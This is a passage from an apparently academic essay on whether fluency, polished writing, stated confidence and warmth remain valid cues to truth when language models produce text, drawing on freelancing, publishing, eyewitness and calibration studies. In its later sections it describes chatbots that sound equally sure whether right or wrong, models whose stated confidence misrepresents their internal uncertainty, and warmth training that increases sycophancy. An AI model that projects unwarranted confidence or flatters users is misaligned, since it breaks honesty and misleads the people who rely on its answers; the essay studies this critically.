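The right-hand side is a weighted average of the rates at which true and false statements feel fluent. The rate for true statements exceeds that average exactly when it exceeds the rate for false ones. So fluency is evidence of truth exactly when true statements are more likely to feel fluent than false ones. The proportion of true statements in the environment doesn't matter, as long as there are some of each kind.

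Suppose someone reads 1,000 statements, of which 600 are true. Of the true statements, 70 per cent feel fluent, compared with only 40 per cent of the false ones. Now suppose a language model rewrites them all without changing their content, and 95 per cent of both kinds then feel fluent.

| | Fluent, true | Fluent, false | Not fluent, true | Not fluent, false | True if fluent | Cue validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
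| Original text | 420 | 160 | 180 | 240 | 72% | 0.30 |
| Rewritten text | 570 | 380 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 0 |

Noticing that a statement is fluent should raise a reader's confidence in it from 60 to 72 per cent in the original text, but should leave it at 60 per cent in the rewritten text. The model has not lied, and the statements are as accurate as before, but a reader who still treats fluency as a sign of accuracy will be too confident in nearly all of them.

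Reber and Unkelbach use a different standard. They consider only statements that a person has seen or heard before, and they assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent. P(*T* | *F*) then equals P(*T*). Following process reliabilism, they count fluency as a reliable cue if P(*T* | *F*) is above one half. Under their assumptions, this means that most of the statements the person has seen or heard are true. They think this is usually the case, since speakers generally say what they believe. They cite a study of online cancer information that found errors in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, both on Wikipedia and in a professional database. They make an exception for advertising and political campaigns, where people repeat falsehoods on purpose.

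This standard is too easy to meet. The rewritten text in the table would meet it because 60 per cent of the fluent statements are true, even though fluency no longer helps anyone tell which ones. Reber and Unkelbach's own example has the same weakness. They imagine 100 repeated statements, 90 of them true, and people who accept 60 per cent of the true ones and 60 per cent of the false ones. These people judge 58 statements correctly (54 true ones accepted and 4 false ones rejected), which is better than chance. But someone who picked 60 statements at random and believed only those would do equally well on average, and someone who believed all 100 would get 90 right. The example shows that believing statements works well when most of them are true, but it isn't evidence about fluency in particular.

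The standard can also be too hard to meet, as a calculation by one of their reviewers shows. Suppose that only one in a thousand of all possible statements is true, and that a third of the true statements feel fluent but only a thousandth of the false ones do. A fluent statement then has about a one in four chance of being true. That is less than one half, but roughly 250 times the chance for a statement picked at random.

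Reber and Unkelbach argue that, across everything a person might hear, true statements feel fluent more often than false ones. There is only one correct figure for the height of the Great Pyramid but any number of wrong ones, so people should hear the correct one more often than any particular wrong one. True statements also fit together, and experiments suggest that people more easily process material that fits together. Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that the first argument fails when a particular falsehood has become established. Language models may make it easier to establish a falsehood, since anyone can use them to state it in hundreds of ways.

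*Truth feels easy* reports five experiments, with 712 participants in all, that tested whether true statements feel more fluent than false ones. Participants found true statements easier to read, but a larger replication found that this held only for statements they already knew to be true. When they didn't know, true and false statements felt equally easy. So the ease came from people's beliefs about a statement rather than its truth. This matters for the cue validity account of manipulation, whose first condition is that the cue is normally reliable. People need a cue to truth mainly when they don't know the answer. If an unfamiliar claim feels no easier on a single reading when it is true, then ease of reading wasn't a reliable cue in that situation even before language models. The ease that comes from hearing a claim repeatedly may still have been one.

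### Training people to distrust ease

The habit of trusting fluent statements seems to be learned. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, argues that people associate fluency with truth because the two usually go together, and he tried to teach participants the opposite. In training, participants saw statements that were easy to judge, such as that a day has 24 hours or that aluminium is heavier than gold. One group saw all the true statements in high contrast and all the false ones in low contrast, and another group saw the reverse. Both groups then judged obscure statements, for instance about how cactuses reproduce. The first group more often believed the statements that were easier to read, which is the usual truth effect, while the second group more often believed those that were harder to read.

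In a further experiment, Unkelbach trained people with contrast but tested them with repetition. Those who had learned that easily read statements were false also became less inclined to believe repeated ones. This suggests that they had learned something about the feeling of ease, whatever produced it, but later experiments have cast doubt on that. When researchers varied contrast and repetition independently, a reversal learned with contrast did not carry over to repetition, and they found it harder to reverse the effect by training people with repetition than with contrast.

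More evidence supports the conclusion that people can interpret fluency in more than one way. Unkelbach and Stahl found that repetition automatically makes a statement more fluent, but that people can change what they take the fluency to mean. Earlier work had shown that people who believe most familiar statements are false use familiarity as a sign of falsehood. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* describes a similar flexibility and explains it by what people have learned about their environment.

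People may be slow to learn to discount the fluency of AI-generated text, because ordinary experience is much less helpful than Unkelbach's training. His participants knew at once which statements were false, and fluency perfectly predicted falsehood. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may never find out whether the answer was right. And if the chatbot's true and false answers are equally fluent, the user would have to learn that fluency is unrelated to truth, which probably takes many more cases than learning that it signals falsehood.

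She might also learn to treat chatbots as a special case. Reber and Unkelbach compare the reversal to what experienced readers know about murder mysteries, where the obvious suspect is never guilty. Such readers don't conclude that obvious suspects are innocent in real life. But to learn this way, she has to know what kind of text she is reading, and AI-generated text is often unlabeled.

### Tailored job applications

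The validity of polished writing as a sign of ability is calculated in the same way, with the quality of the writer's work in place of the truth of a statement. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how something of no use to an employer can still show who is able. If able people can produce it more easily than others, they may be the only ones who find it worth producing. A carefully written application can show ability in this way, but only as long as writing it takes effort.

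Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this pattern on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024, which they divide at the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A language model scored the proposals on nine criteria. Five measured tailoring to the job, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post and understood the task's complexity. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, correct English and a professional tone. Tailoring counted double, and a proposal lost all its tailoring points if the worker had copied nearly the whole text from another of their applications. Scores ran from 0 to 18.

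Before ChatGPT, the highest-scoring proposals won jobs nearly four times as often as the average one. Galdin and Silbert controlled for price, reputation and other things employers could see, and found that a proposal scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as lowering his price by $25.67. That is a lot for jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Most of the benefit came from tailoring the proposal to the job post, which was worth about $27 per standard deviation, compared with about $7 for the other four criteria together. So employers were mainly looking for evidence that the applicant had read the post, and good grammar and a professional tone did little for an application.

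They had good reason to. Workers who spent longer on an application, measured from their first click on the post, wrote more tailored proposals, even when Galdin and Silbert compared applications by the same worker. The average time was only a minute and a half. Galdin and Silbert measured quality by whether the hired worker finished the job and received five stars from the employer. Each extra point on the proposal score went with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of a five-star job, or about five percentage points per standard deviation.

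For comparison, they used jobs posted after 26 March 2024, when the market had had time to adjust. The average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5. Proposals written with an AI tool that Freelancer.com had introduced in April 2023 averaged 11.9, and among these, workers who spent more time had lower scores. The score no longer predicted five-star jobs. The estimate was practically zero and, although based on only 1,659 jobs, precise enough to rule out anything near the earlier figure. Employers also valued a one-standard-deviation difference in score less than before, at $14.85.

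This illustrates Brunswik's distinction between cue validity and cue use. Validity fell to about zero, while use fell by about two-fifths. Employers in 2024 were thus still giving weight to a feature that seems not to have predicted how the job would turn out.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Galdin and Silbert could observe how a job went only for workers who were hired, and those hired despite a poor proposal probably had something else in their favour. The market also changed in other ways, with applications per job roughly doubling and more of them coming from newcomers. AI may have changed the coding jobs themselves, and the researchers could not see whether a worker had used ChatGPT outside the platform. They estimate that if written proposals carried no information, employers would hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth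 14 per cent more often. This widely quoted estimate comes from a simulation, not from observed hiring.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, come closer to isolating the effect of AI by studying the launch of Freelancer.com's own writing tool. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so the study could compare them with the rest. The data include over five million cover letters from eight months of 2023, and tailoring was measured by the overlap in keywords between the letter and the job post. Workers who used the tool wrote much more tailored letters, and those who had been worst at tailoring improved most. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer started falling within a month and fell by 52 per cent. Experienced employers changed their behaviour most.

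The correlation also fell for letters that workers had written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell the difference. Honest paediatricians suffer in the same way when impostors adopt official-sounding names. Employers turned instead to workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22 per cent. This presumably helps established workers at the expense of new ones.

Cui and colleagues' main result is about which cues employers responded to. They also found no change in overall hiring or in the share of jobs completed, which suggests that losing the cue did no great damage, at least in the five months after the launch. But these figures could stay the same even if employers were choosing worse workers, as long as those workers still finished the job.

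### Complex scientific papers

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question about research. They collected 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from three large repositories covering most of the sciences. To identify those written with AI, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its word choice with that of the originals, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts.

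Kusumegi and colleagues mainly measured writing by its complexity, which increases with sentence length and the number of syllables per word. Complexity is nearly the opposite of processing fluency, because complex text is harder to read. Complex text may still impress readers, because writing precisely in technical language takes some command of the subject. To measure quality, they checked whether papers posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

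Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be in print if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they did. The papers with signs of AI had more complex writing on average. The same reversal appeared in all three repositories, and again when the researchers replaced the complexity score with promotional language or word length alone. They also found it among all 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, using reviewers' scores as the measure of quality.

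Both groups of papers date from the same period, so this doesn't compare papers from before and after language models. Authors chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Kusumegi and colleagues say they haven't established a cause. They also acknowledge that their method probably misses authors who edited the AI's text heavily, so the papers it detects may come disproportionately from authors who edited little. Among those papers, very complex prose could mean that the AI wrote more of the text and the author took less care. That would produce the reversal even if complexity itself had no effect.

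Publication is also a problematic measure of quality, because peer reviewers read the prose and it may influence their verdict. Perhaps complex writing used to help papers get published because it impressed reviewers, and now counts against them because reviewers recognise and dislike a chatbot's style. In that case, the study would have measured how reviewers use the cue rather than whether the cue tracks quality. A five-star rating on Freelancer.com is also an opinion, but the employer gives it after seeing the work.

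Complex writing may also no longer mean what it used to. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024. In 2024 the vocabulary became markedly more complex while sentence structure became simpler, especially in papers by scholars from countries where English isn't the main language. A reviewer who associates long words with careful thought would now find them in all sorts of papers.

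### Fluency and accuracy in AI answers

None of these studies tests whether a chatbot's more fluent answers are more likely to be right, which is the question its users face. No published study appears to measure this directly, by having readers rate how easy AI answers are to read and checking the same answers for accuracy.

Researchers who evaluate AI systems tend to score fluency and accuracy separately. For example, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to judge which of two responses is more fluent and instructs it to ignore correctness. This measures fluency more cleanly, but finding a correlation between fluency and accuracy would require scoring the same answers on both.

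The closest thing to such a study is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which 15 models each answered 737 legal questions. Language models then rated how directly each answer addressed the question and how well it agreed with an expert's answer. GPT-4.1 and GLM 5.2 rated agreement, and GLM 5.2 was also one of the 15 models tested. The three models with the highest average ratings for directness (Qwen2.5 72B, Nova Lite and Command R) were among the four with the lowest for agreement. GPT-5.4 came fourth for directness and first for agreement.

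These averages compare whole models, so they don't show whether a given model's more direct answers are more often right. Directness is also a poor measure of fluency, since a clumsily written answer can still be direct. And the ratings come from language models, which may be swayed by fluency. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models judged whether answers were correct after seeing the reasoning behind them. When extra factual statements interrupted the reasoning, nearly all the models accepted fewer answers. This may be because the text no longer flowed, as the paper suggests, or because the additions were irrelevant. Either way, a study that relied on AI judges alone might find a link between fluency and accuracy only because the judges favored fluent answers. The Colombian study reduces this risk by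 giving its judges an expert's answer for comparison.

Even a good study might find little, because most AI answers now read smoothly, and a feature that hardly varies can't do much to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AI answers read smoothly partly because developers train models on the preferences of raters who like polished answers. Fluency could also mislead someone who consults both chatbots and people, if she trusts a chatbot's smooth but mistaken answer over a pharmacist's halting but correct one.

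### Whether the applicant manipulates the employer

Suppose a programmer barely looks at a job description and has a chatbot write a tailored proposal for the job. The evidence from Freelancer.com suggests that this can meet all three conditions of the cue validity account: tailored proposals used to go with good work, by 2024 they no longer did, and employers still gave them some weight. If the proposal gets him the job, the account implies that he has manipulated the employer. That seems right, since he has made it look as if he read the description carefully.

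But if the applicant reads the description, writes the proposal himself, and asks the chatbot only to correct his English, the corrections don't hide what the employer wants to know, which is whether he can program and whether he has understood the job. If she tends to take bad grammar as a sign of bad programming, they may even give her a more accurate impression. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, cites research by Emma Wiles and her colleagues on a tool that helped job seekers with their writing but did not generate text for them. The tool led to more hiring, with no evidence that employers were less satisfied. The same help would be deceptive if the job were to write English copy, because it would hide the ability the employer was trying to judge.

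Scientists can make a similar defence. Kusumegi and colleagues found that, after authors began using AI, output increased most among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, by 43 to 89 per cent depending on the repository. Polished prose used to be partly a sign that the author had grown up speaking English, which has no bearing on the quality of the research.

The account has more difficulty with a programmer who still reads the post, thinks about the task and writes a tailored proposal without AI. The employer can't tell his proposal from the automated ones, and tailoring no longer predicts good work across the proposals she receives. If his proposal wins her over, all three conditions hold, so on this account he has manipulated her by writing an honest proposal.

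That can't be right. A defender could say that the relevant environment contains only proposals written by hand, where tailoring may still be informative, but the employer can't choose from only those proposals. It would be better to require that the cue be counterfeit, meaning that the person using it lacks what it normally indicates. The honest programmer took the trouble his letter suggests, so he would not count as manipulating the employer. But the account could then no longer rely on cue validity alone. It would have to consider whether the person has what the cue indicates in each case, and an adviser who always sounds certain would not count as manipulating anyone on the occasions when he happened to be right.

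Whether an AI-written letter manipulates an employer also depends on what she knows. In Vaccari's theoretical model, she can't see which applicants used AI, but she knows what the tools can do and what they cost. In one possible outcome, weaker applicants pay for AI, stronger ones write by hand, and both submit the same letter, so she treats each of them as average. She overrates the weaker applicants and underrates the stronger ones, but she gives the letter no more weight than it deserves, so it would be odd to say that anyone had exploited her trust in it. Real employers seem to fall somewhere between this and the old habit of trusting fluent writing, with experienced employers furthest from the habit. The same AI-written proposal could therefore manipulate a newcomer to the platform and have no effect on someone who has hired there for years.

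An applicant may reply that he has little choice, because a plain letter now looks like indifference. Vaccari's model partly supports this. Even when able applicants can still distinguish themselves, AI may force them to produce more elaborate letters than before, because their rivals can easily imitate the old ones. This is a reasonable excuse for someone who uses AI to present abilities he really has, but a much weaker one for someone who uses it to pretend he has read a job description.

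## Expressed confidence

An employer who has stopped trusting polished letters can interview the applicants and listen to how sure they sound. People express confidence through their tone, phrases such as "I think" or "I'm certain", and occasionally percentages. How closely confidence matches accuracy depends heavily on the circumstances, as research on eyewitnesses to crimes shows.

### Eyewitnesses

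At a trial in 1985, Jennifer Thompson confidently identified Ronald Cotton as the man who had raped her, and the jury convicted him largely on her evidence. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA tests cleared him. When the police had first shown her a set of photographs, she had hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying "I think this is the guy". She became surer after the police confirmed her choice. By 2000 she remembered having been completely confident from the start.

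Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that courts in several American states have drawn the wrong lesson from cases like this by discouraging juries from relying on a witness's confidence. Wixted and Wells agree that confidence at a trial means little, but they think confidence at the first identification is a very good guide to accuracy if the police run the lineup properly. A proper lineup contains one suspect, who doesn't stand out, and at least five people whom the police know to be innocent. The police tell the witness beforehand that the culprit may not be there. The officer in charge doesn't know who the suspect is, and asks the witness how sure she is as soon as she has chosen.

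In combined data from 15 experiments in which people tried to pick out a culprit from a fair lineup, witnesses who chose the suspect with at least 90 per cent confidence were right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for those whose confidence was 20 per cent or less. High confidence was much less trustworthy in unfair lineups, where the suspect stood out. In two experiments that compared fair and unfair lineups, accuracy among the most confident witnesses fell from 100 to 80 per cent in one and from about 86 to 66 per cent in the other.

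A cue can be very useful even when its correlation with the truth looks modest. In the 15 experiments, very confident witnesses were wrong 3 times in 100 and very unsure witnesses 36 times in 100. A juror would surely want to know which group a witness belongs to. Yet if the two groups were the same size, the correlation between confidence and accuracy would be about 0.42, nearly the same as for the human advisers in the earlier example. The American Psychological Association cited a figure of 0.41 in 2014 when it warned a court about confident witnesses.

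The percentages also depend on how often the suspect is guilty. In experiments of this kind, the suspect is usually guilty in about half of the lineups. If the police were less careful about whom they suspected, and only a fifth of their suspects were guilty, the accuracy of equally good and confident witnesses would fall from 97 to about 89 per cent.

Experiments on feedback help to explain what happened to Thompson. In 1998 Wells and Bradfield showed people a lineup without the culprit, so everyone who picked somebody was wrong. They told some of these witnesses, "Good, you identified the suspect", and then asked how confident they had been when they chose. Those who heard the remark remembered being much surer than those who did not. Across later studies, such remarks raised confidence in mistaken identifications by about one standard deviation, enough to make an average witness more confident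 than roughly five in six of those who heard nothing. Witnesses who heard the remark also remembered having a better view. Most denied that it had influenced them, but it had affected them as much as it affected the others. Feedback raises confidence less in witnesses who chose correctly, so it also makes confidence a less reliable sign of accuracy.

Researchers largely agree about this later inflation. *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* (Wixted, Wells and colleagues, 2021) reports that many witnesses who were certain in court had first identified the suspect hesitantly or not at all. Researchers agree less about how far to trust a confident first identification. *Eyewitness confidence may not be ready for the courts* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) points to newer laboratory research that casts doubt even on confident first identifications. Elizabeth Loftus and Brandon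 Garrett contributed to both papers. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) warn against assuming that confidence is informative only if the police meet all the requirements.

A confident tone is a good guide to the truth only if the speaker's words reflect how sure she is, and she tends to be surer when she is right. Thompson spoke sincerely at the trial, but her certainty no longer reflected what she had seen. With chatbots, the problem is often that the wording doesn't reflect how sure the model is.

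### Listeners who catch a mistake

Listeners can sometimes find out that a speaker's confidence means little. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. According to the British Psychological Society's description of the experiment, participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it showed that the confident witness could be sure and wrong. The researchers conclude that people should express appropriate confidence, or "the thirteenth stroke of the clock will cast the other twelve in doubt".

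In later work, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain that people assume confidence is a valid cue when they know nothing else about a speaker. Once they have evidence of how well the speaker's confidence matches her accuracy (her calibration), they rely on that instead. This seems to take some maturity. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults found badly calibrated speakers less credible, but children of five and six did not.

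Adults therefore don't simply believe whoever sounds sure, but they have to know that a speaker has made a mistake before they can discount the speaker's confidence. Tenney and colleagues told their participants about a mistake, but nobody pointed one out to Cotton's jury. The record of Thompson's hesitant first answer would have been more useful to the jurors than her manner.

### Chatbot explanations and their readers

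Readers who can't check a chatbot's answer are in much the same position as a jury. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared two estimates of how likely an answer was to be right, one based on the model's internal workings and the other made by readers. The three models they used, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are now old.

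A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probability the model assigned to its chosen option as its internal confidence. For trivia questions with short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability it assigned to "true". Then they had the model write an explanation. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

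The study distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an adviser gets 60 of 100 questions right and always says he is 60 per cent sure. His calibration is perfect, but his stated confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to believe. Another adviser also gets 60 right. She says she is 95 per cent sure of 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 75 per cent sure of the other 50, of which only 15 are right. She is badly overconfident, but the answers she is more sure of are much more likely to be right.

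Researchers often measure discrimination by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.5 for the adviser who is always 60 per cent sure and about 0.81 for the overconfident one. Cue validity depends on discrimination. A listener who knows that an adviser exaggerates can lower all the adviser's figures, but no such correction will make a constant figure informative.

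Steyvers and colleagues found both kinds of gap. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60 for each model, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The models contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached participants.

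The choice of questions probably exaggerates both gaps. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of internal confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. A participant who expected a chatbot to do better than that may have been correct about ordinary use. The wide range also makes internal confidence look better at separating right answers from wrong ones than it would if the models were nearly certain of almost every answer. Even so, participants saw explanations of the same answers, and should have scored above 0.60 if the wording had reflected the models' doubts.

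In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure"), at different lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Participants responded strongly to the confidence phrases. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Length is thus another cue that people use without good reason, at least when a model will write as much as it is asked to.

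The researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of how likely the answer was to be right. To simulate the effect of accurate phrases, they kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" with a doubtful answer. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This agrees with Levy's view that people use such features sensibly once someone makes them valid. But the simulation relied on existing responses, and no participant used an assistant that consistently expressed its doubts accurately.

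Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They knew little about the subjects and agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time, so learning that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one. The main reason to admit doubt is that people outside the laboratory can then ask a pharmacist or look up the answer.

### Confidence figures from newer models

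Studies of newer models mostly ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This is convenient, but ordinary users rarely ask for one. A model could report 60 per cent confidence when asked and still, by default, give the same answer without expressing any doubt. These studies show whether a model can report its uncertainty, but readers also need it to do so unprompted.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On average the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. One test asked the models to guess the age at which someone of a given sex and current age would die, and to state the chance that the guess was close. When close meant within a year, the models put the chance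 at 34.2 per cent on average, but the true chance, based on official life tables, was 9.6 per cent.

On this test, the models that developers market as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated 53.5 per cent confidence on average and scored 54.2 per cent. The others stated 66.5 per cent and scored 52.8. For Claude Haiku 3, the weakest of Anthropic's models in the study, overconfidence rose almost exactly as fast as the difficulty of the question, which is what happens when a model states the same confidence for every question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models generally, which give near-maximum confidence over 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

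Larger models can do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses at random and states 25 per cent confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103. Five models did worse than the random guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

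The Brier score rewards both accuracy and honest confidence, but one can partly separate the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7 per cent of the time. If it had stated that figure for every answer, it would have scored 0.143 (0.827 × 0.173). It did better than that, so its confidence must have tended to be higher when it was right. A human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, was right only 70.5 per cent of the time. Stating 70.5 per cent every time would have scored 0.208. The volunteer scored 0.105, almost level with the best models, and so was probably better than they were at knowing which answers to doubt. But one volunteer can't represent people in general.

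The results differ for harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Of these, 87 were clear questions that were still open. The model's average forecast was 61.7 per cent, but it solved only nine, or 10.3 per cent. Some overconfidence was likely because the model was asked for problems that looked solvable, so the list would include those whose difficulty it had underestimated. Its forecasts still partly separated solved from unsolved problems, with an AUC of 0.714, though this figure is uncertain with only nine successes. The correlation between forecast and success, calculated from the published results for each range of forecasts, is roughly 0.27.

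These forecasts are a problem for the cue validity account. A mathematician would benefit from using them to choose where to start, but if she took them literally, she would expect about 54 solutions and get nine. Her mistake would come from trusting the stated confidence, yet the second condition would not hold, because the cue's validity is well above zero. The account covers uninformative confidence but not confidence that is informative and wildly exaggerated. A defender could also require the cue to be roughly as strong as it appears, but would then need to measure calibration as well as cue validity.

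Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found stated confidence much less informative. Six models had to match three short texts about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal text, and several models attributed it to an adult. For five of the six models, confidence was unrelated to accuracy or was higher when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 was right 23 per cent of the time with 88 per cent average confidence, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94 per cent of the time with only 67 per cent. Anyone who trusted the more confident of these two models would have chosen the less accurate one. But Lee used only three texts and chose them because they would mislead anyone who associates formality with age, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary questions.

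A model can contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but their stated confidence depends on something almost unrelated to it. The researchers greatly reduced the calibration error by reading the internal estimate and adjusting the model so that its stated confidence matched. Steyvers and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in the wording of explanations.

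### What makes overconfidence costly

A patient may leave a doctor who was certain of a wrong diagnosis, and other patients may hear about it, so doctors have a reason to admit when they are unsure. Experiments by Tenney and colleagues suggest that people penalize confident speakers more than hesitant ones who make the same mistake. Without that difference, the penalty wouldn't encourage speakers to admit doubt. A chatbot loses nothing when a user notices its mistake, though the company that sells it may.

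Users may still learn to discount a chatbot's confidence. The 2026 studies of stated confidence didn't test readers, and Steyvers and colleagues tested them only briefly, so this research doesn't show whether regular users learn to do so. As with fluent text, they can learn only where mistakes come to light. Even then, if the chatbot sounds equally sure of everything, a user who catches a mistake can only lower her trust in all its answers. At best, her trust in each answer will come to match how often the chatbot is right overall. This would correct her overconfidence but wouldn't help her decide which answers to check.

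ChatGPT's warning to users that it can make mistakes has the same limitation. It appears whether an answer is right or wrong, so its cue validity is zero. It may make people more careful in general, but it doesn't show them which answers need that care.

A scoring rule comes closer to the human penalty. Suppose an answer has a probability *q* of being right and a model states its confidence as *p*. Its expected Brier score is:

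*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

The derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* = *q*. If an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, saying "60 per cent" gives an expected score of 0.24, while saying "95 per cent" gives about 0.36. As with Tenney and colleagues' witnesses, a confident mistake is penalised more heavily than a hesitant one. The rule also penalises needless hedging, which a listener may not notice.

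However, someone has to apply the rule, and it covers numbers rather than tone. A company could get an excellent score on a test like ConfidenceBench without changing how confident its chatbot sounds in ordinary prose. By contrast, a listener who catches a person's mistake penalizes the speaker for the same words that misled her.

### Confidence that nobody designed

A model may sound uniformly confident without anyone intending it to or wanting users to be too trusting. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the people who rate answers during training may prefer assured explanations. Alternatively, once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

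Police lineups provide a human parallel. In 2001 the psychologists Garrioch and Brimacombe gave volunteers a fixed script for running a lineup and led some of them to believe that the culprit was in a particular position, although he wasn't in the lineup at all. Witnesses who chose the person in that position became much more confident if the volunteer held this belief, even though the volunteers had been told to stick to the script. Wixted and Wells say that preventing such influence "is not an integrity issue", because people give away what they believe without knowing it.

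When inflated confidence of this kind persuades a jury, the three conditions of the cue validity account can all hold. Since the witness and the officer may both be sincere, one can say that the jury came to its verdict through a manipulative influence without saying that anybody manipulated it. The same description fits a chatbot whose tone stays confident whether or not its answers are right. (A chatbot that is always confident and nearly always right is a harder case.)

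Responsibility changes once someone knows about the effect and can prevent it. A police force that has read the research on feedback and still lets officers congratulate witnesses can't claim innocence as easily as the officers in Cotton's case. An AI company is in a similar position if it knows that its model's wording hides doubts the model could express. The company is like the jeweller who first doubled her prices by accident and then did it deliberately, except that it may have legitimate reasons for delay. Steyvers and colleagues' method, for example, required prompting the model twice for each answer. Those who think manipulation requires intent could call an unjustified delay negligence, which would usually be a milder charge.

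The stricter version of the account, which requires the cue to be counterfeit, is more precise about models that sound equally confident in every answer. A confident tone normally indicates that the speaker has little doubt, so it is counterfeit when the model's internal confidence is low but honest in this sense when that confidence is high, even if the answer is wrong. Researchers can therefore identify which confident answers misrepresent the model's uncertainty without establishing what anyone at the company intended.

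## Politeness, warmth and agreement

A doctor who admits she isn't sure can still win a patient's trust by being kind or by telling him his guess was good. Chatbots often do both. Kindness suggests that the speaker means well, while agreement suggests that the listener is right, so the two cues can fail in different ways.

### What the cues indicate between people

Psychologists who study first impressions distinguish warmth, the sense that someone intends to help rather than harm, from competence. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to infer good intentions. Good intentions have some bearing on accuracy, since a person who wishes you well has less reason to lie to you. But the inference takes two steps, from warmth to good intentions and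 from good intentions to accuracy, and it gets weaker at each. If the correlation were 0.5 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, and warmth had no other connection with accuracy, the correlation between warmth and accuracy would be only 0.15 (0.5 × 0.3).

Good intentions can even make someone's opinion less reliable. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship. A friend might call your bad novel wonderful because she means well, so you can't rely on her opinion of it.

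Research on warm chatbots starts from how people perceive warmth and doesn't establish how often warm or polite people are right. This is a problem for the cue validity account, whose first condition is that the cue normally goes with the truth. If politeness has never tracked accuracy, someone who believes a chatbot because it is polite is making a mistake, but the account doesn't count the influence as manipulative. A defender could answer that politeness is a cue to goodwill, and that a polite chatbot manipulates people into thinking that it, or the company behind it, cares about their interests. This makes the first condition easier to meet, but applying the second would require finding out whether the goodwill is missing, which is much harder than checking an answer.

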